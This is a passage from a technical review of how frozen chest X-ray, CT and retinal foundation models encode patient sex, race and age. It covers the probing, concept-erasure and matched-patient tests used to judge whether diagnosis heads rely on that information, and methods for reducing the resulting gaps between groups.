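Researchers can inspect the feature space without a probe. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the features vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Researchers then compare the groups along each direction, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether two groups' distributions differ more than chance would explain.

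In the disease network, the first component mainly separated sick from healthy patients. Glocker and colleagues found no significant difference between women and men along this component, and a significant difference in only one of the three pairs of racial groups. In the multitask network, sex dominated the first component, disease separated best along the second, and race appeared mostly in the third and fourth. So even a network that strongly encoded race and sex kept them largely separate from disease. The disease network's output was less reassuring, because its effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients than for White or Asian patients. They found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that inspection can miss weak relationships.

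In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same inspection to a frozen foundation model, comparing Google's chest X-ray backbone with the DenseNet from their earlier study. Google had pretrained its model on everyday images and then on more than 800,000 chest radiographs from India and the United States. Outside researchers could obtain the model's features but not its weights.

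The test compared women with men and each pair of racial groups along the first three components, for a total of 12 comparisons. Ten were significant for the foundation model and four for the DenseNet. The test patients were balanced by race, with age and prevalence controlled, so differences in age or prevalence are unlikely to explain the result.

Glocker and colleagues also trained three disease heads on the foundation model's features, one linear and two with several hidden layers. They measured performance as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. For "no finding", the heads did 6.8% to 7.8% worse for women than their average over all subgroups. For effusion, they did 10.7% to 11.6% worse for Black patients. The DenseNet's published results imply smaller shortfalls of roughly 3% and 5%. The foundation model's heads also did worse overall than the DenseNet, especially for cardiomegaly.

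The paper concludes that the foundation model may be unsafe for clinical use. The performance results support caution, but they don't show that group differences in the features caused the gaps. The DenseNet's whole backbone was trained on CheXpert, while the foundation model's stayed frozen, and the authors acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. A fairer comparison would give both backbones new heads and include at least one other frozen backbone.

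### Why a plot can miss what a probe finds

None of the first four principal components of the DenseNet's features differed significantly by sex, yet SPLIT predicted sex from those features with an AUC above 0.90. PCA ranks directions by how much the features vary along them, and a direction that separates the sexes well may account for very little of that variation.

Suppose two uncorrelated features each have a standard deviation of 10 and are unrelated to sex. A third has a standard deviation of 1 within each sex but averages 3 points higher in women. A plot of the first two principal components shows only the two large features, with women and men completely mixed. The third feature makes up less than 2% of the total variance, but a linear probe can use it to predict sex with an AUC of 0.983.

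Ten tests were significant for the foundation model and four for the DenseNet, so group differences were more prominent in the foundation model. But training for disease makes disease a larger part of the variation, which can push group differences out of the leading components without removing them. The first three components held more than 53% of the DenseNet's variance and 37% of the foundation model's. The tests don't measure how accurately a probe could predict the group from either model.

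Sourget and colleagues found the same mismatch in newer models. Their PCA plots for MedImageInsight showed no clear pattern by sex, race or age, but linear probes on its features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98, race with 0.78 and age with 0.87.

### Radiologists, feature removal and CT scans

Features can contain information that radiologists don't usually see. Yang and colleagues chose 480 images from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age and race, and asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging, to judge all three attributes from the images alone. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race. Besides the results for sex and race given above, the probe on CheXzero's features had an AUC of 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.83 for Black women.

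The comparison favours the probe, which had learned from labelled examples, while the radiologists had no training for the task. The radiologists also had to choose one category per image. A reader whose graded scores would give an AUC of 0.921 gets only 0.841 from yes-or-no answers, if the scores follow bell curves and the cutoff lies halfway between the groups. These disadvantages probably don't explain the whole gap in identifying race, but they make its size hard to interpret.

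Deleting the most revealing features does little to hide a patient's group. Santos, Marzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings*, trained neural-network probes on the 1,376 features of Google's chest X-ray model and the 512 of BiomedCLIP. They ranked the features by influence on each probe, removed up to half, starting with the most influential, and retrained the probe. The AUC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and predictions of age, ethnicity and insurance type hardly changed.

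The features must therefore reveal much of the same information. If they were uncorrelated and equally informative, removing half would lower a linear probe's AUC from 0.80 to 0.72, and removing the most informative half of unequal features would lower it further. Removing whole directions works better against linear probes but can still leave information behind. After *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* applied linear concept erasure to RAD-DINO's features, the AUC for sex dropped from 0.998 to 0.683 with a linear probe but only to 0.994 with a small neural network.

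Probes on CT embeddings also predicted sex with an AUC of 0.998, race with an AUC of 0.878, and age with a typical error of 3.8 years in *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024). Sex is usually harder to predict from retinal photographs, and probe performance depends on the dataset as well as the backbone. Sharma's probe on RETFound explained 65% of the variation in age on PAPILA but only 18% on ODIR-5K, a larger retinal collection.

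Bahre, Hamidi and colleagues (2024) seem to offer contrary evidence in *Fairness of AI Models in Vector Embedded Chest X-Ray Representations*. They compared disease classifiers trained on features with classifiers trained on the original images from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The feature-based models generally detected disease better and had fairer diagnosis rates. The researchers suggest that weaker demographic signals in the features may have contributed. A follow-up, *Embedding vs Image-Based AI* (2025), again found that feature-based models were fairer, with no loss in diagnostic performance.

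The paper by Santos and colleagues, which shares several authors with the 2024 paper, does not necessarily contradict it, because a backbone can discard some of the group information in an image and still keep plenty for a probe to detect. The performance results are harder to reconcile with those of Glocker and colleagues, whose feature-based heads were less accurate and performed less evenly across groups than a network trained on images. Neither result establishes a general rule about frozen features.

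### What a positive probe does not show

Even if a probe can predict a patient's group from the features, the disease head may not use that information. The probe learns its own weights, which may be very different from the disease head's, as in the earlier example with two features. Their predictions can therefore be unrelated even when both use all the same features.

Glocker and colleagues therefore call a positive SPLIT result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses group information. They compare SPLIT to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. The sensitivity is perfect only if the probe is at least as flexible as the disease head. A linear probe barely detects sex in MedCLIP's features, but a disease head with a hidden layer might still use information about sex.

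Santos and colleagues warn that models may use demographic information implicitly, and Yang and colleagues suggest that encoding this information might drive underdiagnosis. A probe can't confirm either hypothesis, though both are reasonable. Evidence from other methods is mixed. Inside Precision Medicine, a news outlet, reported a study in which models that predicted demographics more accurately had wider fairness gaps. But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* that linear disease heads barely used sex and race, even though both were strongly encoded.

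## Testing whether a diagnosis relies on group information

A disease head relies on group information if removing that information would change its predictions. A probe can't test this because it only shows whether the backbone's features contain the information. An indirect test is to check, across many models, whether those that encode more group information also have larger performance gaps between groups. Two studies that did this reached different conclusions.

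### Encoding strength and gaps between groups

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports a strong link between how well a network encodes a patient attribute and the size of its underdiagnosis gap between two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and patients aged 80 to 100. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, varying the finding, the patient attribute, the training method, the settings and the random seed. They measured encoding by the AUC of a linear probe.

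| Finding | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| No finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

Judging by the p-values, each correlation was probably computed from roughly 24 to 34 networks. The networks differ in learning rate and other settings, which could affect both the encoding and the gap, so the correlations don't show that encoding causes the gap.

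The researchers also tested the networks on five outside collections, which gave 42 combinations of collection, finding and attribute. For 5 of 16 combinations of finding and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones on the outside data. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about the group worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. DANN, which penalises a backbone for features that reveal the group, had the smallest average gap on outside data of the training methods.

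The p-value for that comparison of selection rules is about 10⁻⁹³, which is smaller than a rank-sum test on 42 settings can produce. The researchers presumably ran the test on 1,000 resampled averages, and more resampling can make such a p-value smaller without new data. The direction of the result may well be right, but the evidence is much weaker than the p-value suggests.

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent link. The study kept RAD-DINO frozen and varied the adapter, the trainable part between the backbone and the final linear heads. The simplest version had no adapter, so the heads used the summary vector directly. Another used a small neural network as the adapter. The most elaborate, attention pooling, learned which parts of the image to draw on, using features from four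 of the backbone's twelve layers. The table gives the average AUC over eight labels on MIMIC-CXR and the AUC for distinguishing Black patients from all others.

| Adapter | Average AUC for the labels | AUC for identifying Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.816 | 0.893 |
| Small neural network | 0.838 | 0.809 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.857 | 0.880 |
| Attention pooling, layers 2, 3, 11, 12 | 0.861 | 0.945 |
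| Attention pooling, layers 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.864 | 0.946 |
| Attention pooling, layers 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.865 | 0.951 |

Of the four layer combinations, the early layers encoded race least but had some of the largest differences in AUC between groups. Layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 encoded race almost as strongly as any combination and also had some of the largest differences, so the results don't show that weak encoding widens gaps. The comparison covers one backbone and one hospital, and Gupta and colleagues don't test whether the gaps differ between adapters by more than chance.

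Both results can be true, partly because the studies measured different gaps. The 2024 correlations concern error rates at a threshold, while Gupta and colleagues measured AUC on a test set they had rebalanced. As in the earlier example of a shifted group, a linear head's use of group information affects the error rates but not the AUC. In *FRAME*'s experiment, adding race information did not widen the AUC gap, which fits this explanation.

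The group information also had different origins. The 2024 networks started from weights learned on everyday photographs, but training on disease labels then adjusted their backbones. If age helped predict the label, this training could lead the backbone to encode it, so strong encoding in those networks may partly result from their use of age in diagnosis. RAD-DINO encoded race before anyone trained a disease head on it, so the strength of that encoding is little evidence of whether the head uses race.

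Finally, the effect of encoded group information on a diagnosis depends on the training data. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, trained networks to detect effusion on two versions of the same chest X-ray data. In the biased version, patients with effusion were 11.2 years older on average than patients without it, and in the balanced version the ages were about equal. They then compared networks from both versions whose features predicted age equally well, with a typical error of about nine years. Among patients with the same disease status, the odds of a positive result changed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by about 47% in those trained on biased data.

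### Comparing the disease direction with the group direction

The simplest test of whether a linear head relies on group information needs no retraining. Let w be the head's weights, and let δ be the difference between the two groups' average features among patients with the same disease status. Among these patients, the groups' average scores differ by w·δ. Dividing this difference by the standard deviation of the scores within a group shows how large the shift is.

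The angle between w and δ is less useful, because a head can be almost at right angles to the group direction and still produce different average scores for the two groups. In the earlier example with two features, disease raises one by 2 points, and women average 3 points higher than men on the other. A head that weights the sex feature a tenth as much as the disease feature is at 84 degrees to the group direction, but at a threshold of 1 its false-positive rate is 0.24 for women and 0.16 for men.

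Even a clear shift doesn't prove reliance on the group. If healthy members of one group more often have signs that resemble the disease, a head that uses only disease-related features will also give them higher scores. A stronger test removes the group difference from the features and refits the head.

Kim and colleagues tested 24 attributes on 230,697 radiographs of 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. The attributes were age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records. For each attribute, they used a linear regression to predict every backbone feature from the attribute, subtracted the prediction, and fitted a new logistic regression to predict the finding from what remained. For a two-valued attribute such as sex, the subtraction gives both groups nearly the same average features. They repeated this for ten findings and six backbones, none of which was pretrained on these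 patients, for a total of 1,440 measurements.

| Attribute | How well a linear probe predicts it | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | AUC 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | AUC 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Age | 56% of variation | 0.012 |
| Race (Black or White) | AUC 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | AUC 0.942 | below 0.001 |

The backbones encoded sex more strongly than any other two-valued attribute, but removing it barely reduced diagnostic performance. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly an attribute is associated with a finding, explained 51% of the variation in performance loss. For the two-valued attributes, encoding strength explained less than one additional percentage point.

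Removing race didn't make the heads' performance noticeably more equal across racial groups either. The gap between the highest and lowest AUC among the four groups, averaged over the six backbones, went from 0.071 to 0.070.

An AUC loss as small as 0.0015 can still reflect some use of group information, because AUC is not very sensitive to shifted scores. In the bell-curve example with d = 2, suppose 53% of one group and 47% of the other are sick, and the head can tell the groups apart perfectly. Removing the group difference as Kim and colleagues did would then lower AUC by 0.0015. Before the removal, at a probability cutoff of 0.5, sensitivity would be 0.86 for the first group and 0.83 for the second, and false-positive rates would be 0.17 and 0.14, a gap of about 0.03. So the heads may use race a little. But Kim and colleagues found false-positive gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 for age and race,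 so by this rough estimate the average direct use of race is too small to explain the race gap.

The test covers only information that a linear head can use. After the removal, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. When Kim and colleagues repeated the removal for five attributes with a nonlinear method, heart failure and age still mattered most, and sex and race least.

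### Changing the encoding during training

Brown and colleagues' method, ShorT ("shortcut testing"), changes how strongly a network encodes an attribute such as age and checks whether the network's fairness changes too. The network has one backbone with a disease head and an age head, and training updates the backbone for both. The developer multiplies the age head's updates to the backbone by a chosen factor, which pushes the backbone to encode age more strongly if the factor is positive and less strongly if it is negative.

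For effusion, Brown and colleagues trained 125 networks on NIH ChestX-ray14, using 25 factors and five random seeds for each. They then probed each frozen backbone for age and recorded the average error. The 125 errors should span the range from 6.4 years, the error of a network trained only to predict age, to 13.6 years, the error from guessing the average age.

The test measures unfairness by how steeply the odds of a positive result change with age, averaging the slopes for sick and healthy patients. If networks that encode age more strongly are also more unfair, age is probably serving as a shortcut. A larger error in predicting age means weaker encoding, so a shortcut would produce a negative correlation between that error and unfairness.

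| Task and data | Difference in average age, disease against no disease | Correlation of age error with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years older | −0.22 |
| Effusion, biased data | 11.2 years older | −0.67 |
| Effusion, balanced data | about equal | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne, skin photographs | 18.6 years younger | −0.18 (not significant) |

The method gave the expected answer on both the biased and the balanced effusion data, which served as a check on it. In the acne data, acne was strongly associated with youth, and the networks encoded age and missed acne more often in older patients. Yet changing the encoding of age had no clear effect on the unfairness. The gap may instead arise because acne looks different in older patients, or because the training data include too few of them. A developer who had measured only the encoding and the performance gap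 would probably have concluded that the networks were using age as a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues found a shortcut for race and cardiomegaly on CheXpert. Stronger race encoding, measured by AUC, went with more unfairness (correlation 0.47). Some networks that encoded race less were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

ShorT gives better evidence than the correlations across ordinary networks because the researchers changed the encoding on purpose. However, it shows whether a shortcut is present, not how large it is. It also retrains the backbone, which the developer of a frozen system can't or won't do. Such a developer could add a small trainable layer on top of the frozen features and apply the same updates to that layer, but Brown and colleagues didn't test this.

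### Erasing an attribute from frozen features

Concept erasure works on saved features, so it needs no access to the backbone. The developer erases the attribute from every patient's features, fits a new disease head, and measures how much AUC falls. Refitting lets the head use other features to make up for the erased direction, so the drop in AUC reflects only what the remaining features can't replace.

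The simplest form is projection. If μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' average features, the group direction is

u = (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|

and the erased features are

z̃ = z − (u·z)u

For example, if u = (0.6, 0.8) and a patient's features are (2, 1), then u·z is 2 and the erased features are (0.8, −0.6). After erasure, all patients have the same position along u, and the groups have the same average features. To erase age, a developer can split patients into two groups at age 60. To erase age and sex together, the developer makes the two directions perpendicular and subtracts both components.

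Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that group information is linearly erased if and only if all groups have the same average features. Linear erasure means that no linear classifier predicting group can achieve a lower expected loss than one that gives everyone the same prediction, for any of the usual training losses.

Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), equalises the averages with the smallest possible average change to the features. It first whitens the features, which means rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction. It then removes the direction associated with the attribute and undoes the rescaling. LEACE also handles attributes with many values, such as age in years. On PAPILA, Sharma found that a linear probe could still explain 9% to 19% of the variation in age, depending on the backbone, after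 projection with a split at age 60, but none of it after LEACE.

For a single two-valued attribute, it makes little difference to this test whether we use projection or LEACE. Both remove the same direction, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that such methods lead to identical predictions after refitting an unregularised linear head.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and strictly only the data used to fit the erasure. If two groups have the same average on a feature but one varies three times as much, LEACE leaves the feature unchanged, and a neural network can still use it to tell the groups apart. On ODIR-5K, a small neural network identified patients aged 60 or over from RETFound's features with an AUC of 0.722 before LEACE and 0.721 after it. In the earlier example from *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, a neural network could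 still identify sex after the erasure, although the erasure reduced underdiagnosis gaps between age groups. If the disease head has a hidden layer, linear erasure therefore doesn't prove that the head no longer has group information.

### Three explanations for a loss of accuracy

Erasing age information could make a glaucoma head less accurate for either of two reasons. The head may have treated old-looking eyes as diseased because glaucoma becomes more common with age, which Sharma calls a shortcut. Or the signs of glaucoma may resemble those of ageing, since both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Erasing age information would then also erase part of the disease signal. Sharma calls this an overlap and treats it as sound biology, although it could still give a healthy older patient a high glaucoma score.

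Accuracy can also fall because of the erasure itself, even if the head made no use of the group. If the groups differ by the same amount among sick and healthy patients, the difference between their average features is

μ₁ − μ₀ = c + (π₁ − π₀)Δ

Here c is the difference between patients of the two groups with the same disease status, π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two groups that are sick, and Δ is the average difference between sick and healthy patients. He et al. derive a more general version. If disease is more common in one group, the group direction contains some of the disease direction. Erasing the group direction then forces the refitted linear head to give both groups the same average score, which it can only do by lowering the scores of patients in the group with more disease.

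In the example with two features, suppose 60% of women and 40% of men are sick. A linear head fitted to both features has an AUC of 0.924, and one that ignores the sex feature has an AUC of 0.921, so the group information adds 0.003. After erasure, the best linear head has an AUC of 0.907. Losing the group information accounts for only 0.003 of this 0.017 drop, so the full drop would be a poor measure of how much the head relies on that information.

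The method used by Kim and colleagues subtracts the whole difference in averages, including the part due to disease, so it can lower accuracy even when the head made no use of the attribute. This loss grows with the association between attribute and finding. Part of the link they found between odds ratios and losses therefore comes from the method itself. Their near-zero losses for sex and race are easier to interpret than their larger losses for heart failure.

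He and colleagues found a large loss of this kind in real radiographs. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest tube, so the tube and the disease often appear together. In their 19,237 radiographs from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of those with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. They used LEACE to erase information about the tube from RAD-DINO's features and then refitted the disease heads.

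| Features | AUC, linear head | AUC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| Tube erased with LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 |
| Tube erased within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.903 |

The neural network's performance dropped little after LEACE, so most of the disease information was still in the features, but in a form the linear head could not use. Treated cases also became harder for the linear head to detect than untreated ones, which is the marking down that the formula predicts.

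The last row shows results for He and colleagues' alternative, which erases only the difference between patients with the same diagnosis. It avoided about three quarters of the linear head's loss. The alternative also did better than LEACE in comparisons between patients who had no tube, with an AUC of 0.854 against 0.808, so the difference isn't all due to keeping the tube as a shortcut, although some of the original AUC surely came from that shortcut.

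### Matching patients before erasure

Sharma's test removes the association between the attribute and the disease before erasing anything.

1. Fit a disease head to all patients, erase age and sex from the features, refit the head, and record the loss of AUC on patients outside the training data.
2. Pair each diseased patient at random with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
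3. Repeat the erasure and the refit on these pairs alone.
4. Reassign age and sex at random among the paired patients, erase the resulting directions, and record the loss. Do this 20 times and take the average.
5. Subtract the average loss in step 4 from the loss in step 3 to get the excess loss. Repeat the process for 20 different pairings.

In the pairs, age and sex barely predict disease, so a shortcut based on them doesn't help. In the formula above, π₁ − π₀ is close to zero, so erasure no longer removes the disease direction by accident. An overlap remains, because the disease still resembles ageing. A clear excess loss therefore points to an overlap rather than a shortcut.

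Step 4 includes shuffled attributes because erasing any two directions can reduce diagnostic performance. In an early layer of DINOv2, erasing the real attributes reduced performance for cardiomegaly on matched patients by 0.023, and erasing shuffled attributes reduced it by 0.024, so the 0.023 drop is not evidence of a strong overlap between the diagnosis and group information.

Sharma ran the test on three retinal and three chest X-ray backbones. The ranges below cover the three backbones for each task. A negative excess means that erasing the real attributes reduced diagnostic performance less than erasing shuffled ones.

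| Task | Loss on all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.032 to 0.090 | −0.017 to −0.003 | not run |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.008 to 0.022 | −0.001 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| Cardiomegaly, NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0.016 to 0.026 | 0.002 to 0.008 | −0.0005 to 0.0002 |
| Effusion, NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0.013 to 0.022 | −0.0003 to 0.0004 | −0.0004 to 0.0004 |

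Matching on age alone would have been misleading for cardiomegaly. With that matching, all three backbones still had an excess loss in at least 18 of 20 pairings, but the excess disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. The same happened with RETFound on ODIR-5K. A developer should therefore match on every attribute that the erasure removes.

PAPILA had only 79 age-matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well. The heads still detected glaucoma in these eyes with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80, so age was not their only source of information. But the estimates are imprecise. In a check on an earlier layer of DINOv2, the 95% interval for the change in AUC on matched eyes was −0.033 to +0.029, so the test could easily miss a modest overlap on this dataset.

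Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains every loss in the table. The test gives good evidence against a large overlap on the two bigger datasets. But it can't distinguish a shortcut from the damage caused by erasure itself, because matching removes both and the shuffled attributes have no association with disease.

On ODIR-5K, for example, erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012 on all eyes and by almost nothing on matched eyes. By Sharma's stated rule, this pattern indicates a shortcut. Yet Sharma describes cataract as a disease without one, because the heads still reached an AUC of about 0.96 when age could not help them, almost as high as when it could.

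The evidence for an age shortcut is stronger on PAPILA because it doesn't depend on erasure alone. Among eyes without glaucoma, the score's rank correlation with age was 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K. An overlap could also produce such a correlation, but the matched test found no overlap.

The backbone that encoded age most strongly was not always the one with the largest loss from erasure. On PAPILA, DINOv2 encoded much less age information than RETFound but had the largest loss, 0.090. On ODIR-5K, DINOv2 had the smallest loss.

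### Checks with known answers

A test that never finds an overlap is informative only if it would detect one that existed. Sharma therefore altered the data so that the correct answer was known in advance.

In one check, Sharma kept all the glaucoma eyes in ODIR-5K and chose younger healthy patients, which widened the age difference between the classes from 5.3 to 9.3 years. With RETFound, the loss on all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss on age-matched patients hardly changed, from 0.006 to 0.005, because matching removed the added association between age and glaucoma, as intended.

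In another test, Sharma moved the features of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the disease made every patient look older. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an excess loss of 0.007 for glaucoma and 0.024 for cardiomegaly. Half that shift produced excess losses of 0.004 and 0.010. The real excess loss for cardiomegaly was at most 0.0002, far below the loss produced by either shift.

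The test can underestimate an overlap or miss it. With the larger shift on ODIR-5K, the loss on all patients was 0.125, but the excess loss was only 0.007, because the refitted head recovered much of the erased signal from other features. Sharma planted another overlap by making the disease label depend on each patient's position along the age direction, and the test didn't detect it.

The test can also give false alarms. Sharma created artificial labels that depended on true age and on a feature direction unrelated to age, which is a pure shortcut. The test gave no false alarms in six attempts with RETFound, but it gave three in six with DINOv2, with excess losses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 AUC as the smallest overlap that the test can resolve. The labels marked a tenth of ODIR-5K's 6,713 eyes as diseased, and with fewer pairs the smallest resolvable overlap will probably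 be larger.

### Fine-tuning and reliance on age

These tests apply to one set of features, and the results can change if a developer later unfreezes part of the backbone. Sharma retrained the last 4 of RETFound's 24 blocks on each retinal dataset, with three random seeds.

| Dataset | Version | AUC | Correlation of score with age, eyes without glaucoma | AUC on all eyes minus AUC on age-matched eyes |
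|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | Frozen | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA | Fine-tuned | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.097 to 0.111 |
| ODIR-5K | Frozen | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K | Fine-tuned | 0.910 to 0.912 | 0.15 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning barely changed the AUC but nearly doubled the strength of the link between scores and age in healthy eyes. On ODIR-5K, it raised the AUC substantially but strengthened the link with age only slightly. PAPILA is much smaller, and its healthy patients are younger than its glaucoma patients, so the experiment can't show whether dataset size or this age gap caused the different results.

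A hospital can compute the last two columns using only the model's scores and the patients' ages and diagnoses. It can therefore compute them for a commercial system whose features it can't access, and recompute them after every update.

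## Choosing whether to correct the head, the features or the pretraining

The earlier tests can suggest where a gap between groups comes from, and a developer must then decide how much of the system to change. A new threshold or head leaves the backbone unchanged. Erasing group information changes the features, which affects every disease head that uses them. Retraining or replacing the backbone takes the most work and means repeating all the earlier tests. A larger change can fix more kinds of fault, but often doesn't, so it makes sense to start with the smallest change that fits the test results.

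### Refitting or replacing the head

A new head can help if the old one fitted the features poorly or had learned a shortcut from its training data, but it can't add disease information that the features lack. Developers often refit the head on balanced data, with equal numbers of patients from each group or extra weight on the smaller group.

Balancing had little visible effect on the AUC gap between women and men when *FairMedFM* compared linear heads on frozen features from chest, skin and eye images. The AUCs for women and men, each averaged over the three datasets, differed by 0.0053 with ordinary training and by 0.0056 when patients were resampled. Two other bias-reduction methods gave differences of 0.0054 and 0.0046.

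These averages may hide larger gaps in single datasets. In the benchmark, women had the higher AUC on the chest radiographs and men on the eye images, so the two gaps partly cancel in the average. Ordinary training favoured men on average, while resampling favoured women. Resampling evidently changed the heads, but we can't tell from the size of the average difference whether it made them fairer.

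In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) replaced the linear head with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Unlike a linear head, XGBoost can weight features differently for different kinds of patients. They froze a DenseNet-121 pretrained on CheXpert, compressed its 1,024 features with PCA, and trained the new head to detect cardiomegaly, lung opacity, edema and effusion.

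On CheXpert, the XGBoost head improved overall performance and narrowed the gaps for sex, age and race. A ResNet-50 backbone gave similar results. Logistic regression also narrowed the sex and age gaps but had less effect on the race gap. Combining XGBoost with active learning produced the smallest gaps. Active learning repeatedly selects the images with the least certain predictions for the next round of training. The combination also worked best on MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a different hospital.

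For effusion in women, the gap in false-negative rates among White, Asian and Black patients fell from 0.023 to 0.010. The rate fell from 0.159 to 0.149 for White women and from 0.154 to 0.143 for Black women, but rose from 0.136 to 0.139 for Asian women. The original gap was small, and Black patients make up only 7% of the data, so chance could explain much of this change.

The main results are hard to interpret because they are measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it rises with prevalence. In CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients have cardiomegaly. In the bell-curve example with d = 2, a head with an AUC of 0.921 for both groups would have an AUPRC of 0.77 at 18.3% prevalence and 0.69 at 11.5%. The original network's race gap in AUPRC, averaged over the four conditions,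 was 0.087. Prevalence differs less between the groups in the other three conditions, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the study's results can't show how much it does explain.

Mottez and colleagues also chose their settings with a score that subtracts the sex, age and race gaps from the AUPRC, which favours the new head over a ready-made network not tuned for fairness. Random forests, another method based on decision trees, performed near chance on features that worked well with logistic regression, which suggests a problem with how some heads were set up. The study gives good reason to try a nonlinear head, but not to expect it to close a gap.

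Flexible heads can also be worse for privacy. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari trained 200 heads on random halves of their patients and measured how well an attacker could tell whether a patient's images had been in a head's training data. On RAD-DINO's features, the attack had an AUC of 0.694 against a linear head and 0.907 against a small neural network trained for 30 passes through the data. The neural network was no better at diagnosis (0.766, against 0.772 for the linear head). Stopping its training after five passes brought the attack's AUC back down to 0.694.

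### Erasing group information from the features

Erasure is worth trying if a head relies on group information even with balanced data. Askari and Golnari used LEACE, which gives all groups the same average features, to erase sex, race and age together on CheXpert. They then trained new neural-network heads and measured the underdiagnosis gaps. The table compares each age group with patients aged 60 to 80, and Black patients with White patients.

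| Group | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black patients | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

After erasure, the gap for patients under 40 fell by two thirds on BiomedCLIP but only by a quarter on RAD-DINO. The head may still have been able to use age on RAD-DINO, since a neural-network probe could still identify age groups from its features with an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.561 for BiomedCLIP. Erasure lowered the average AUC for diagnosis by about 0.02 on BiomedCLIP and 0.01 on RAD-DINO.

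On BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over was 0.027 lower than that of the 60-to-80 group before erasure and 0.035 higher afterwards. This is probably because older patients are more often sick, and erasure lowers the scores of the group with more disease. Even so, the gap between the age groups with the highest and lowest rates shrank from 0.194 to 0.054.

The race result on BiomedCLIP is uncertain because the confidence interval for the change includes zero. For patients under 40, the 95% intervals for the reduction are 0.073 to 0.153 on BiomedCLIP and 0.027 to 0.042 on RAD-DINO. All the intervals come from only three random seeds, each of which split the same 15,000 patients differently, and Askari and Golnari call such intervals crude. They also fitted the erasure to all patients, including the test patients, which a deployed system can't do.

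Erasure was tested only on CheXpert, and the age pattern found there may not hold on other datasets. On NIH ChestX-ray14, the gaps were smaller and the largest age group was 40 to 60.

Another method gave the opposite ranking of backbones. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* used adversarial debiasing, which trains a model for the diagnosis while penalising it if a second classifier can recover the patient's age. On chest CT scans, this cut the age gap in underdiagnosis from 0.333 to 0.069 with MedImageInsight's features and lowered AUC by 0.011. It had no reliable effect with BiomedCLIP's features. Because the two studies differ in method, task and kind of scan, a developer can't use either to predict which backbone will respond.

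The version of erasure from He and colleagues removes only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. If disease is more common in one group, this version is probably a better first choice than ordinary LEACE. It worked better in their chest-tube experiment, but they didn't test it on age or race.

### Why group-blind features need not be fair

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that features without group information are neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

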